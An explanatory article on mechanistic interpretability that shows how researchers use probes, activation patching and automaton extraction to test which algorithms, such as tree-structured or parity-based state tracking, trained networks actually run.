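# Reading state machines and pointer programs out of trained neural networks

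## What it means to find a program inside a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs are good enough, but nobody specifies how the function should arrive at them. Anyone who has the network's file can read off every weight and, for a given input, every intermediate value, or activation. Researchers therefore already have a full causal account of any answer the network gives, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) remark in *Causal Abstraction*. However, that account consists of too many multiplications and additions for a reader to take in.

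Looking for a program inside a network means looking for a much shorter description of how the network works that is still true. For example, the network might keep one bit and flip it at certain symbols, or it might hold a reference to an earlier word and follow that reference when it needs the word. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a network's behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the field's favourite comparison to a 2021 report from the AI company Anthropic, which likened the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The goal is older than the field's name, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), counts the researchers who extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks in the 1990s among the field's forerunners.

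### Machines and their memory

Most of the programs that researchers have proposed for networks use one or more of five devices.

- A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol. A turnstile is one: a coin takes it from locked to unlocked, and a push takes it back.
- A counter is a whole number that the program can raise, lower and compare with zero. One counter is enough to check that the round brackets in a formula balance.
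- A stack is a pile of items on which the program can add and remove only at the top. Checking ([ ]) takes a stack, because each closing bracket has to match the kind of bracket opened last.
- A tape is a row of cells along which the program moves in both directions, reading and overwriting as it goes. With a tape, a program can check whether the second half of a string repeats the first by going back and forth and crossing off matching symbols.
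- A pointer is a stored reference that the program follows to an item kept elsewhere. In a library, the shelf mark on a reader's slip is the pointer, the same mark on the spine of the book is the address, and the book is the payload.

The rule for a finite-state machine is usually written as q(t) = δ(q(t−1), σ(t)), where q(t) is the state after t symbols, σ(t) is the symbol at step t, and δ is the transition rule. Such a machine can distinguish only as many situations as it has states. A counter, a stack or a tape has no such limit in theory, but a trained network always does, because it holds finitely many numbers at finite precision. Saying that a network contains a stack therefore means that it behaves like one down to some depth, and a finite-state machine with enough states could match it to that depth.

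### How networks carry information forward

A recurrent neural network has nearly the same form as a finite-state machine. It takes in a sequence one symbol at a time and carries forward a vector (a list of numbers), its hidden state:

h(t) = g(h(t−1), u(t))

Here u(t) is the vector for the symbol at step t, and g is the same trained function at every step. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) describes a recurrent network as a machine of this type with infinitely many states. Such a network can imitate any finite-state machine whose rule g can represent. The obvious way to find the machine's states is therefore to look in the hidden state for groups of vectors that each act as a single state.

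The transformer, the design behind most current language models, has no such loop. It takes in all the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) together and keeps one vector at each token position, the residual stream. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write a layer as

h′ = h + Attn(h), followed by h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

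where Attn stands for the layer's attention heads taken together and MLP for a small network that works on each position separately. Because layers only add, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier components have contributed, so researchers can ask what each component put in.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It scores the query at one position against the keys at that position and earlier ones, then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It averages the values using these weights, applies a linear map and adds the result to the residual stream at the query's position. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and the values and the linear map determine what it copies. A head that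 puts nearly all its weight on one position does something close to following a pointer, while one that spreads its weight evenly averages the values over the text so far.

A transformer has no loop, and its number of layers is fixed, sometimes at as few as six. Its input can run to thousands of tokens, so a single pass can't devote one layer to each symbol. If a transformer still behaves like a finite-state machine on long inputs, it must do so in some other way.

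### One answer by three routes

The parity of a string of bits is whether the number of 1s in it is odd or even. The parity of 1011 is odd, and at least three programs will produce that answer.

The first is a machine with two states, Even and Odd. It starts in Even, switches state at every 1 and stays in the same state at every 0. On 1011 it goes from Even to Odd, stays in Odd, returns to Even and ends in Odd.

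Another program counts the 1s, gets 3, and divides by 2. The remainder is 1, so the parity is odd.

Another way to compute parity is to combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one remains. The pair 10 has odd parity and the pair 11 has even parity, so together they have odd parity. A string of 100 bits needs seven rounds of pairing, whereas the two-state machine needs 100 sequential updates.

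All three programs give the right answer on every string, so only their intermediate values can distinguish them. Only the counting program ever computes the number 3, which separates 1011 from 1000 even though the answer is the same for both. Only the tree computes the parity of the last two bits by themselves. Other values occur in more than one program. For example, the parity of the first two bits is both a node of the tree and the state of the two-state machine after two symbols, so finding it in a network would not show which of those two programs was running.

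The two-state machine fits the loop of a recurrent network. Liu and colleagues prove that a single transformer layer is enough for the counting program. An attention head that weights all positions equally computes the average of 1011, which is 3/4. The average and the string's length determine the count, and the MLP computes its remainder when divided by 2. They also prove that the tree works for any finite-state machine, with a number of layers that grows as the logarithm of the input length. In the general case, the tree combines instructions rather than states. For example, 1 means "switch", 0 means "leave alone", and "switch" followed by "leave alone" amounts to "switch". Liu and colleagues call such solutions shortcuts because their depth grows more slowly than the input length.

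### Probes

To find out which of these values a network holds, researchers usually begin with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen quantity from the network's activations. They freeze the network, run it on many inputs and record the activations at one place. They label each record with the true value of the quantity, such as the parity so far, then train the classifier on some of the records and test it on the rest. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of training a probe to guess the input language from the first hidden layer of an English-French translation model, to learn whether that layer carries this information. If the layer did not vary with the language, the probe's error would stay high.

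A good score shows that the information is there and that a simple procedure can extract it, but not that the network itself extracts it. The probe may be doing the computing. If a network only copied the four bits of 1011 into its activations, a sufficiently powerful probe could still compute the parity. Many researchers therefore keep to linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations. A linear probe cannot compute parity from raw bits, so its success would suggest that the network had done most of the computation. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, records the common belief that linear probes reveal the features a network uses, along with the worry that more complex probes infer features it does not use.

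Even a linear probe doesn't show whether a network uses the information the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this by training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, some on an ordinary dataset and others on a control dataset in which a given linguistic property, such as the tense of the main verb, could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both groups of models. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall a case in which badly designed probes appeared to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the distinction between available and used information as well established, and describes the residual stream as holding far more than shows in the model's next word. A network doesn't have to remove information it doesn't use, and in a transformer such information can easily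 persist because layers only add to the residual stream.

### Interchange interventions

Experimenters test whether a network uses a value by changing the value and seeing whether the answer changes with it. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations at a chosen place. The experimenter then runs the network on a second input, the base, replaces the activations at the same place with the recorded ones, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and reads the output.

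Suppose someone believes a network computes parity by the tree and guesses where it stores the parity of the last two bits. They can test this by running the network on a base string, 1011, and replacing the stored value with the one from a source string, 0010. Both strings have odd parity, but the last pair is even in the base and odd in the source. After the swap, the tree would combine an odd first pair with an odd last pair and answer "even", which neither string gives by itself. A network that stored the pair's parity without using it would still answer "odd", even if a probe could read the value perfectly.

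Real networks seldom flip so cleanly, and researchers want a measure of partial effects. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, use the normalised logit difference. (A logit is the score that a network gives to a possible output before it converts the scores into probabilities.) The experimenter starts from a clean input and a corrupted version with a different answer, runs the network on the corrupted version, and patches in activations from the clean run. Let LD be the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer. Then

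NLD = (LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)) / (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted))

With 1011 as the clean input and 0011 as the corrupted one, LD might be 4 on the clean run, −4 on the corrupted run and 2 after patching. The score is then (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, so the patch restored three quarters of the difference. A score of 0 would mean it restored none of it.

Scores on this measure can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and Barez and colleagues warn that they become erratic when the clean and corrupted runs differ little, because the denominator is then close to zero. When the model gets an input wrong, a higher score can mean a worse answer. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a non-transformer language model, therefore takes the absolute value of the denominator. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) adds that a logit difference can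 grow because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell. It advises that right-or-wrong scoring can be better for confirming a hypothesis than for finding one.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is a score of the right-or-wrong kind. To compute it one needs a proposed algorithm and an alignment map, which says which activations of the network stand for which variable of the algorithm. The experimenter makes N swaps in the network, makes the matching swap in the algorithm each time, and counts agreements:

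IIA = (number of swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output) / N

Geiger and colleagues point out that if the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. An IIA score therefore means little without a description of the swaps used. It also needs a baseline, because a network choosing at random between two possible answers would score about 0.5.

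Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method on a task with four shapes in two pairs, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or both pairs differ. With three kinds of shape, there are only 81 inputs, but there are 6,561 combinations of a base with a source, and 531,441 if each of the two intermediate values comes from its own source. Swapping values therefore tests the network far more closely than checking its answers alone could. The researchers first set a network's weights by hand to follow the obvious algorithm, and every swap gave the predicted result. The weights of a trained network give no visible hint of the algorithm, and the researchers had to learn a rotation of the activations before the variables lined up. The freedom to choose the alignment map is useful, but it also brings a danger, which the formal theory of causal abstraction helps to describe and a later section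 discusses.

### Five claims of rising strength

Someone who says that a network "runs the two-state parity machine" could mean any of the following.

1. The outputs match. On the strings in the test set the network answers as the machine would. So would a network that counted.
2. The state can be decoded. A probe can read Even or Odd from the activations after each symbol.
3. The state is causally used. Overwriting those activations with ones from another run changes the answer in the way that the machine predicts.
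4. The account covers the whole computation. No other pathway makes an appreciable contribution to the answer, and every step from input to output has its place in the account.
5. The account holds on inputs outside the test set, such as longer strings or strings made up almost entirely of 1s.

Each of these needs evidence that the ones before it do not supply, but researchers can easily move from one to the next without it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) name two recurring faults in research on language models: causal interpretations that go beyond the evidence, and findings that do not generalise. They argue that observation establishes associations. An intervention establishes how a particular edit affects a particular measure over a particular set of prompts, which supports a claim of causal use on those prompts but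 no stronger claim.

Readers probably overlook the gap between showing that a network uses a component and fully explaining how it gets its answer more often than any other. Barez and colleagues give two measures that help distinguish the two. Necessity is the share of performance that the network loses when the experimenter disables the components being studied. Sufficiency is the share that remains when the experimenter disables everything else. A network could hold the parity in one place, use it, and still get part of its answer from a second mechanism. The components that hold the parity would then score well on necessity but less well on sufficiency. Similar questions arise for circuits, the subsets of components that researchers isolate as responsible for a behaviour.

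Some researchers would reserve the word "mechanistic" for accounts of a complete causal pathway from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would exclude most early work in the field, such as the work on induction heads. These attention heads help a language model continue ABABA with B by finding an earlier A and reading what came after it. A complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises the text as a repeating pattern and how it gets from the attended token to its final prediction.

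### What a verified program would allow

If all five claims held for the two-state machine, someone could check its four transitions by hand, one for each pairing of two states with two symbols. They would then know how the network answers on untested strings, including all of the roughly 10³⁰ strings of length 100, as long as small errors in the activations did not build up from step to step. No set of test cases could establish this. Barez and colleagues likewise say that behavioural tests fall short when a guarantee must hold beyond the tested inputs, or when someone needs proof that a capability is absent, since a test can only show that one is present. They also caution that knowing a mechanism does not automatically bring reliable control over the behaviour.

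Knowing a network's program would also let us predict where it will fail, including failures that tests of its outputs can miss. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to track the states of 19 machines over sequences of 100 symbols. For every machine, including parity, the best of 20 training runs passed 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. But accuracy on parity fell when the researchers changed the proportion of 1s in the strings, which had been one half in training. It also fell sharply on strings longer than those in training. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, made no mistakes in either test.

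Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the transformers were counting the ones. Random strings of 100 bits nearly always contain between 35 and 65 ones, so a network that had learned which totals are odd and which are even would have had almost no training on a total of 90. Accuracy did drop on strings with unfamiliar totals, which fits this explanation, although the researchers do not claim to have worked out in detail how the trained networks operate. Anyone who had known in advance that the network counted could have predicted which strings it would fail on.

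The task and architecture together don't determine the program either. Li and colleagues trained language models to track a set of objects as they were rearranged, and found signs of two different mechanisms, in some cases between models that differed only in the order of their training examples. Models of both types were accurate up to a certain sequence length, usually close to the length used in training, beyond which accuracy dropped steeply. Models whose internal measurements fit one of the mechanisms, a plain tree, tended to stay accurate on longer sequences, a difference that tests on short sequences would not have shown.

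## Writing down rival algorithms and what each predicts

A probe score or a patching result is hard to interpret if the experimenter has only one algorithm in mind, because several others may predict the same result. A careful experimenter therefore starts by listing the algorithms the network could be running and working out what each predicts for the planned tests. Li and colleagues did this for language models that tracked a set of objects through a series of rearrangements.

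### The task

Each input is a sequence of rearrangements of a row of objects. Li and colleagues write a rearrangement as a string of digits that gives each object's new position. For example, 42315 sends the first object to position 4, leaves the second in position 2, and so on, so it turns ABCDE into DBCAE. If 12534 comes next, the row becomes DBAEC. The single rearrangement 32514 turns ABCDE into DBAEC in one step, so it is the product of the other two. The word problem is to compute the product of a whole sequence. S3 is the set of all six rearrangements of three objects, and S5 is the set of all 120 rearrangements of five.

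This is a finite-state machine in which each product is a state and each rearrangement, or action, is an input symbol. One can group the actions in any way, such as multiplying the first two and the next two before combining the results, but changing their order usually changes the answer.

Any rearrangement can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and its parity is odd or even according to the number of swaps. For example, 42315 takes one swap, so it is odd, while 12534 takes two, so it is even. The parity of a long product of rearrangements does not depend on their order, so a network only has to count the odd ones to find it.

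Barrington proved in 1986 that a large class of problems, including simulating finite-state machines and evaluating logical formulas, can be converted into rearrangements of five objects. A network that solved the S5 problem at every length could therefore solve all of them once they were converted.

### Four candidate algorithms

Let a(t) be the action at position t, for t from 0 to 99. The state s(t) is the product of all the actions up to that point. Let h(t, l) be what the residual stream holds at position t after layer l. At the start, h(t, 0) = a(t).

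The sequential algorithm applies one action per layer, from left to right:

h(t, l) = h(t−1, l−1) · h(t, l−1) when l = t

Before layer t, position t holds only its own action. From layer t onwards it holds the state s(t).

The parallel algorithm finishes in a fixed number of layers L, however long the sequence is, so that h(t, L) = s(t) at every position at once. Li and colleagues describe one for S3, which can be pictured as the rearrangements of a triangle's three corners. Each rearrangement is a turn of the triangle, with or without a flip, and each flip reverses the direction of later turns. A network can count the flips before each position to find the direction of the turn there. It can then add up the turns, signed by direction, and take the remainder after division by 3. This remainder and the parity of the flips give the state.

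The associative algorithm is the tree from the parity example, with rearrangements in place of bits:

h(t, l) = h(t−2^(l−1), l−1) · h(t, l−1)

Position 3, for instance, holds a(3) at the start, a(2)a(3) after one layer and a(0)a(1)a(2)a(3) after two. Each layer doubles the number of actions in the product until the product includes the first action, after which the position keeps its state. As in the parity example, most of the intermediate values are instructions rather than states.

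The parity-associative algorithm splits the state into two parts. An early group of layers computes the parity of s(t) by counting odd actions. Whatever else is needed to identify the state, which Li and colleagues call the parity complement and write as κ, builds up along a tree:

κ(t, l) = comp(κ(t−2^(l−1), l−1), κ(t, l−1))

They leave the combining operation "comp" unspecified because different training runs seemed to produce different versions of it. They know of no earlier proposal for solving the problem this way.

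### What each would look like from outside

Li and colleagues planned two kinds of test. In the first, they trained linear probes at every layer to read the state and its parity. The second was prefix patching, a form of interchange intervention that uses a clean input and a corrupted one that differs only in its first action. During the corrupted run, the experimenter replaces the activations at a chosen layer, from the start of the sequence up to a chosen position, with those from the clean run, and checks whether the clean answer comes back. This shows how far along the sequence the first action's influence has moved by that layer.

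| Algorithm | State probe at layer l, for 100 states | Parity probe | Prefix that restores the clean answer at layer l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Right on about l states | Rises in a straight line, or stays flat | About l positions |
| Parallel | Right on all states after a fixed layer | Right on all states after a fixed layer | Any prefix up to the fixed layer; none beyond it, short of the last position |
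| Associative | Right on about 2^l states | Rises with the state probe, or stays flat | About 2^l positions |
| Parity-associative | Right on about 2^l states | Right on all states after a fixed early layer | About 2^l positions if the two answers have the same parity; otherwise nearly all positions once the network has computed parity |

The patching predictions follow from the update rules. After four layers of the associative algorithm, the first action's contribution to the final answer is part of a product of about 16 actions, stored at the end of the first stretch. Patching a prefix that ends before that position leaves the corrupted product intact, and the last position will later read it. In the sequential algorithm, the contribution has moved only four positions after four layers. In the parallel algorithm, the last position has all the information required for the answer by the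 fixed layer, so later changes to earlier positions no longer affect the answer.

The parity-associative algorithm predicts a mixture of two patching patterns. If the clean and corrupted answers have the same parity, only the complement differs, and patching gives the pattern of a tree. If they differ in parity, the last position already has the wrong parity after the early layers, and restoring the first stretch can't correct it. Averaging over both kinds of input gives a middle region where patching restores about half of the difference. No other candidate on the list predicts this region.

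The parity probe can succeed or fail under either the sequential or the associative algorithm, because a network can represent a state without devoting any single direction to its parity. A failed probe therefore doesn't count against either algorithm.

### What the number of layers rules out

On 100 actions, the sequential algorithm needs 99 layers, one for each multiplication. The tree needs only seven, as it did for 100 bits. Li and colleagues' main model, Pythia-160M, has 12 layers and comes from the family of language models described in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). The tree would fit with five layers to spare, but the sequential algorithm could handle only 13 actions.

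Each layer might instead apply several actions. Liu and colleagues consider a network that handles a sequence of length T in √T chunks of √T actions each. Unless the network exploits some structure in the task, its width has to grow about as fast as the number of possible chunks. There are about 60 million possible chunks of ten actions in S3 and 6 × 10²⁰ in S5. So a 12-layer model that is accurate at length 100 is almost certainly not simulating the actions one after another, and we can conclude this without examining its activations.

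Whether the parallel algorithm is a serious candidate depends on the task, for reasons from circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits of simple gates that can solve them. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path, or roughly the time it takes when all gates work at once. A problem is in the class TC0 if circuits of constant depth can solve it at every input length, using a reasonable number of gates that can count how many of their inputs are on. The class NC1 allows only gates with two inputs but lets the depth grow as the logarithm of the input length. NC1 contains TC0, and researchers generally believe it is larger, though nobody has proved this.

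*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) places transformers in TC0 if their numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Intuitively, transformers are highly parallel, and a computation that finishes in a few parallel steps can't contain a long chain of steps that each depend on the last. The S5 word problem is among the hardest in NC1, so if such a transformer with fixed depth solved it at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

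This limit does not apply to S3, because S3 breaks down into counting, as the triangle shows. Liu and colleagues prove that the same holds for every "solvable" machine, using a theorem of Krohn and Rhodes that splits such machines into counters that wrap around and memory cells that inputs can reset. One transformer layer can imitate either part, and the number of layers needed for the whole machine depends on the number of states but not on the length of the input. A machine does not break down in this way if its actions can combine into a set of rearrangements that is not solvable. The smallest such set, called A5, consists of the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking tasks into finer levels. In the easiest level, variables never change once written, and harder levels allow overwriting,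 then limited interaction between variables, and finally any finite-state update.

Liu and colleagues also give an example of an algorithm that a list of general-purpose candidates would miss. A walker on a line of n squares moves left or right and stays put when it hits a wall. The general constructions suggest a depth that grows with n or with the length of the walk, but two layers are enough. The network can find the last wall the walker touched, then work out its position by counting the left and right moves since then. In trained networks, Liu and colleagues found attention heads that picked out the wall positions.

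The theory concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it leaves open how many layers a network needs at length 100. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, give a construction with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for any finite-state machine on n symbols, which comes to 33 layers for 100 symbols. They also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on A5 and recorded the longest input on which the best model at each depth was at least 95% accurate. The results fit the line

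depth = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8

or about 16 layers at length 100. Seven is therefore an idealised minimum, which assumes that one layer can carry out a complete multiplication. Adding width helped far less. At a fixed depth of six layers, their fit implies that a network would need a width of roughly 800,000 to reach length 100, well beyond the widths of 128 to 1,024 that they tested.

For a 12-layer network, the depth line predicts a reach of about 55 actions, but Li and colleagues report that their models were generally accurate up to lengths close to the 100 they had trained on. The two groups trained different models in different ways, so the line probably describes one training recipe rather than a hard limit. It is also hard to predict how a transformer will behave on longer inputs from what it can represent. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026)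 gives two very similar tasks, recognising strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa and recognising strings built from ab and aabb, which differ sharply in whether transformers generalise to greater lengths. According to the paper, no earlier theory explains the difference.

### What the trained models showed

Li and colleagues generated one million different sequences of 100 actions for each of S3 and S5, and used 90% for training and the rest for analysis. In most experiments they started from a Pythia-160M already trained to predict ordinary text, and trained it further to output the state after every action. They repeated the work with other sizes of Pythia, with GPT-2 models, with and without earlier training on text, and with up to 12 orderings of the data.

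The patching results fell into two groups on both tasks. Some models showed the associative pattern, in which the prefix that mattered grew roughly exponentially with depth. Others showed the parity-associative pattern, including its middle region of partial restoration. The probes sorted every model into the same two groups. They could decode parity from early layers in the parity-associative models, but only from the final layer, or not at all, in the associative models.

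The researchers then separated the patching results by parity. When the clean and corrupted answers had the same parity, both types of model showed a tree pattern. When the parities differed, the associative models still showed a tree, but the parity-associative models showed a pattern close to the parallel one, with parity determined at around layers 3 to 5. Separating the results is a stricter test than averaging them, because the parity-associative account predicts a different result for each half of the data.

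Attention patterns provided separate evidence, since a network would need heads that attend to odd actions in order to count them. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd actions than to even ones. In a parity-associative model trained on S3, the two highest scores were 90% and 86%, against 3% for the best head in an associative model. On S5, the scores were 84% and 81%, against 6%. Attention in the associative models formed a tree-like pattern with redundant and crossing connections. The researchers suspect that this pattern is several overlapping trees, each used for the prediction at a different position.

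The two accounts also predict different failures. On long inputs, a model that computes parity separately could get the state wrong but its parity right, while a model with a single product should start getting both wrong at the same length. Li and colleagues measured the input length at which state accuracy and parity accuracy each fell below 98%. In parity-associative models, parity accuracy fell below 98% at a longer length than state accuracy did, and in associative models both did so at the same length.

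They found no sign of the sequential or the parallel algorithm. The absence of the sequential one is unsurprising in a 12-layer model, given the arithmetic above. The absence of the parallel algorithm on S3 is more informative, because a constant-depth solution exists and the models learned only the part of it that counts flips.

### What pushes a model towards one mechanism

A model's mechanism is visible early in training. Associative models improved on parity and state together. Parity-associative models first learned the parity over the full 100 actions, and only then began to get the states right, over gradually longer stretches of actions.

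Architecture and starting weights mattered more than size. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the mechanisms, whether or not they were pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they were not. Li and colleagues classified the models in these comparisons by their accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, rather than by the full set of probe and patching results. This shortcut matched the internal evidence where they had checked it.

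Training a model on another task first could change which algorithm it learned. Models that first learned to predict parity alone became parity-associative, even the pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have become associative. Randomly initialised models always became associative if they were first trained to predict the next symbol in documents with artificial "topics", in which some rearrangements were more common than others. Training first on purely random documents made no difference, so the effect seems to have come from the documents' structure rather than the extra training. When GPT-2 models started with short sequences, two of five became associative and three parity-associative. Li and colleagues had expected short sequences to favour the associative algorithm, because parity is less useful there.

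### Why a matching signature is not proof

Li and colleagues stress that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient conditions for an algorithm. The absence of the associative signature rules out the associative algorithm as they define it, but a model with the signature might be running something else. They expect the exact mechanism to be complicated and to depend on input features that none of the four candidates includes.

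Prefix patching shows where the first action's influence travels but gives much less evidence about what the network computes at each point. Two networks could send information along the same tree and produce similar patching results, even if one multiplied rearrangements exactly and the other relied on memorised cases. The parity complement may well be computed in the second way, since Li and colleagues suspect a brittle heuristic or memorisation. Their tests replaced activations either with those from the clean run, which should restore that run's answer, or with zeros. A stronger test would replace the product of one stretch of actions with a different product and check that the network gives the new answer the algorithm predicts.

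The list of rival algorithms might also be too short. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers from scratch, mostly with four layers, and found that many tracked the full state only for a short opening stretch. On S5, when later predictions had the right parity, they were correct about 1.65% of the time, which is what guessing among the 60 states of that parity would give. On A5, where parity is no help because every state is even, accuracy stayed at chance. After five million training steps, one model trained on rearrangements of four objects was still reliable on only the first nine actions.

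Their explanation is that these models largely ignore order. In 28 runs on seven tasks, shuffling the earlier actions hardly changed the predictions beyond the opening stretch. Zhang and Li prove that, for rearrangements, the only quantities that a model ignoring order can always get right from the third action onwards are parity and those that depend on parity alone. This accounts for the parity stage that Li and colleagues saw, and it extends to tasks where such a model can get a different quantity right. It also adds a fifth candidate algorithm, an exact computation on a short prefix followed by counting that ignores order.

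Zhang and Li also derive a new kind of signature from what a partly correct model fails to distinguish. Suppose the model tracks the positions of only two of the five objects. It can still update step by step, because the next action determines where those two objects go. A tree algorithm would need more information. To join two stretches of actions, it would need to include where the second stretch sends the positions that the two objects reached in the first, and a record of only two objects' movements does not include that. Tracking only some of the objects therefore points to sequential updating, while parity is compatible with both algorithms.

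Zhang and Li found such a stage in recurrent networks trained on A5. In the settings that succeeded, all six runs passed through a period in which the network distinguished the 20 possible placements of two objects and guessed among the three states that remained. When they copied the relevant part of the hidden state from one sequence into another, between 90% and 99.9% of the next 50 predictions followed the copied placement. Five transformers trained on S5 showed no such stage at any of 7,430 checks. However, one transformer modified to feed earlier results back into itself did pass through such a stage, and Zhang and Li do not claim that the difference between architectures holds in general.

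### From permutations to ordinary text

All of these models received the correct state after every action during training, which ordinary language modelling doesn't provide. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turns the permutation task into a record of a programming session, where the text reveals the state only when the program prints it. Transformers still failed, while suitable recurrent networks succeeded.

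Everyday text may require simpler state tracking. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that a model can update the locations of two moving entities independently. Li and colleagues left open whether general language models use either of their mechanisms for situations described in words.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took up that question, again stating the rival algorithms and their predictions in advance. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes, then describes objects being added, removed or moved between boxes, and ends with a question about what one box contains. If a model keeps a running record of the whole scene, a linear probe at the last word should find every object's box. If it gathers information only when the question arrives, a probe should succeed for the box in question and fail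 for the others. In CodeLlama-13B, a general model trained heavily on code, probes for the whole scene stayed below 30% accuracy on the objects mentioned, against about 12% by chance. Probes for the box in question reached nearly 90%, against 50% by chance.

The model might still have worked through the changes to that one box in order, layer by layer. If so, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. Tang and colleagues found no such progression and concluded that the model gathers the relevant changes in parallel at the last word. A linear probe can miss information that isn't linearly encoded, so the result is evidence only against a running record that such a probe can read. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models differ from those of Li and colleagues mainly because their texts name each object whenever something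 happens to it. A model can then search the earlier text for the names, which is impossible when the input consists only of permutations.

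## Extracting a finite-state machine

Li and colleagues knew which states to look for because they had chosen the task. Often nobody knows what machine a network has learned, or whether it matches the rule behind the training data. Researchers then try to extract a machine from the network. Some methods group the network's hidden states into clusters and record the transitions between clusters. Others build the smallest machine that gives the same answers as the network. Nearly all of this work uses small networks trained to accept some strings and reject others. The strings that a network or machine accepts make up its language.

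### Clustering the hidden states

*Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, early 1990s) proposed that training divides a recurrent network's hidden states into well-separated regions, each corresponding to one state of a finite-state machine. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) gives the full procedure for finding these regions.

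1. Divide each neuron's range, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. With N neurons this cuts the space of hidden states into q^N boxes, or 16 boxes for four neurons and q = 2.
2. Put the network in its initial state. The box it occupies is the start state of the machine.
3. Feed in each possible symbol and note which box the new hidden state falls in. A box not seen before becomes a new state of the machine. For a familiar box, record only the transition.
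4. Repeat this from every new state, using the hidden vector that first reached the box, until no new boxes turn up.
5. Mark a state as accepting if the network's output neuron is above 0.5 there, then merge any states that no further input could tell apart.

To test the method, Giles and colleagues had a program generate a ten-state machine at random and did not look at it. They trained four networks on 1,000 strings labelled by this machine, and three learned to classify them all correctly. Clustering produced the same ten-state machine at q = 2 for one network and at q = 2, 3 and 4 for another. The researchers guessed that this was the hidden machine because it was small and kept recurring, and they were right. Other values of q gave a different machine each time, usually a very large one.

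The networks usually misclassified less than 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, while the extracted machine made no mistakes. The machine is therefore useful for finding the rule behind the data, but it misdescribes the network's behavior on every string the network misclassifies. This disagreement between the machine and the network tends to grow with string length. In a similar experiment by Omlin and Giles, networks with eight hidden neurons misclassified 0.84% of strings of up to 15 symbols and 4.61% of random strings of 100 symbols. Their *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996) attributes such deterioration to the instability of the learned states.

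### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen objected that this kind of extraction can produce a finite-state machine where the network has none. He used the usual definition from automata theory, in which two situations are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Clustering instead groups hidden vectors by how close they are to one another.

In some networks, state vectors that start close together soon move far apart. Kolen took a recurrent network with three state units, whose output was A or B depending on the sign of one unit, and started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. The points first fell on both sides of the boundary between A and B at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region that the network's state moves through. Starting from a smaller region would only have delayed this. An extracted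 machine would therefore contain a state from which the same input sometimes leads to A and sometimes to B, even though the network is deterministic.

Kolen's other example is a white dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes r if it is on the right and l if it is on the left. The record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's, and the lengths of neighbouring runs differ by at most one. Wheels turning at different speeds give runs of different lengths. To recognise the runs that all such wheels can produce, a program has to compare two numbers of any size, which takes a counter or a stack. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the program has to match three runs, and one stack is no longer enough. The type of machine therefore depends on how the observer divides the circle, since the wheels are the same in both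 cases.

The wheel example seems a weaker objection to extraction than the diverging points example. A wheel has no outputs, so the observer had to invent them, whereas a trained classifier already has an input alphabet and an output for each string. The objection about nearby vectors applies fully to clustering. A partial reply is to vary q and see whether the extracted machine changes. Giles and colleagues did this throughout the training of a network that had to reject strings with three 0s in a row, a task that requires four states. Once the network had learned the task, the extracted machine had four states after merging for every q they tried.

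Das and Mozer instead changed the network by clustering its hidden states during training, on the assumption that each was a noisy version of one of a finite set of true states. This makes extraction easier but doesn't help with a network already trained in the ordinary way. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, left the network unchanged and divided its states by function rather than position, which is closer to the definition Kolen started from.

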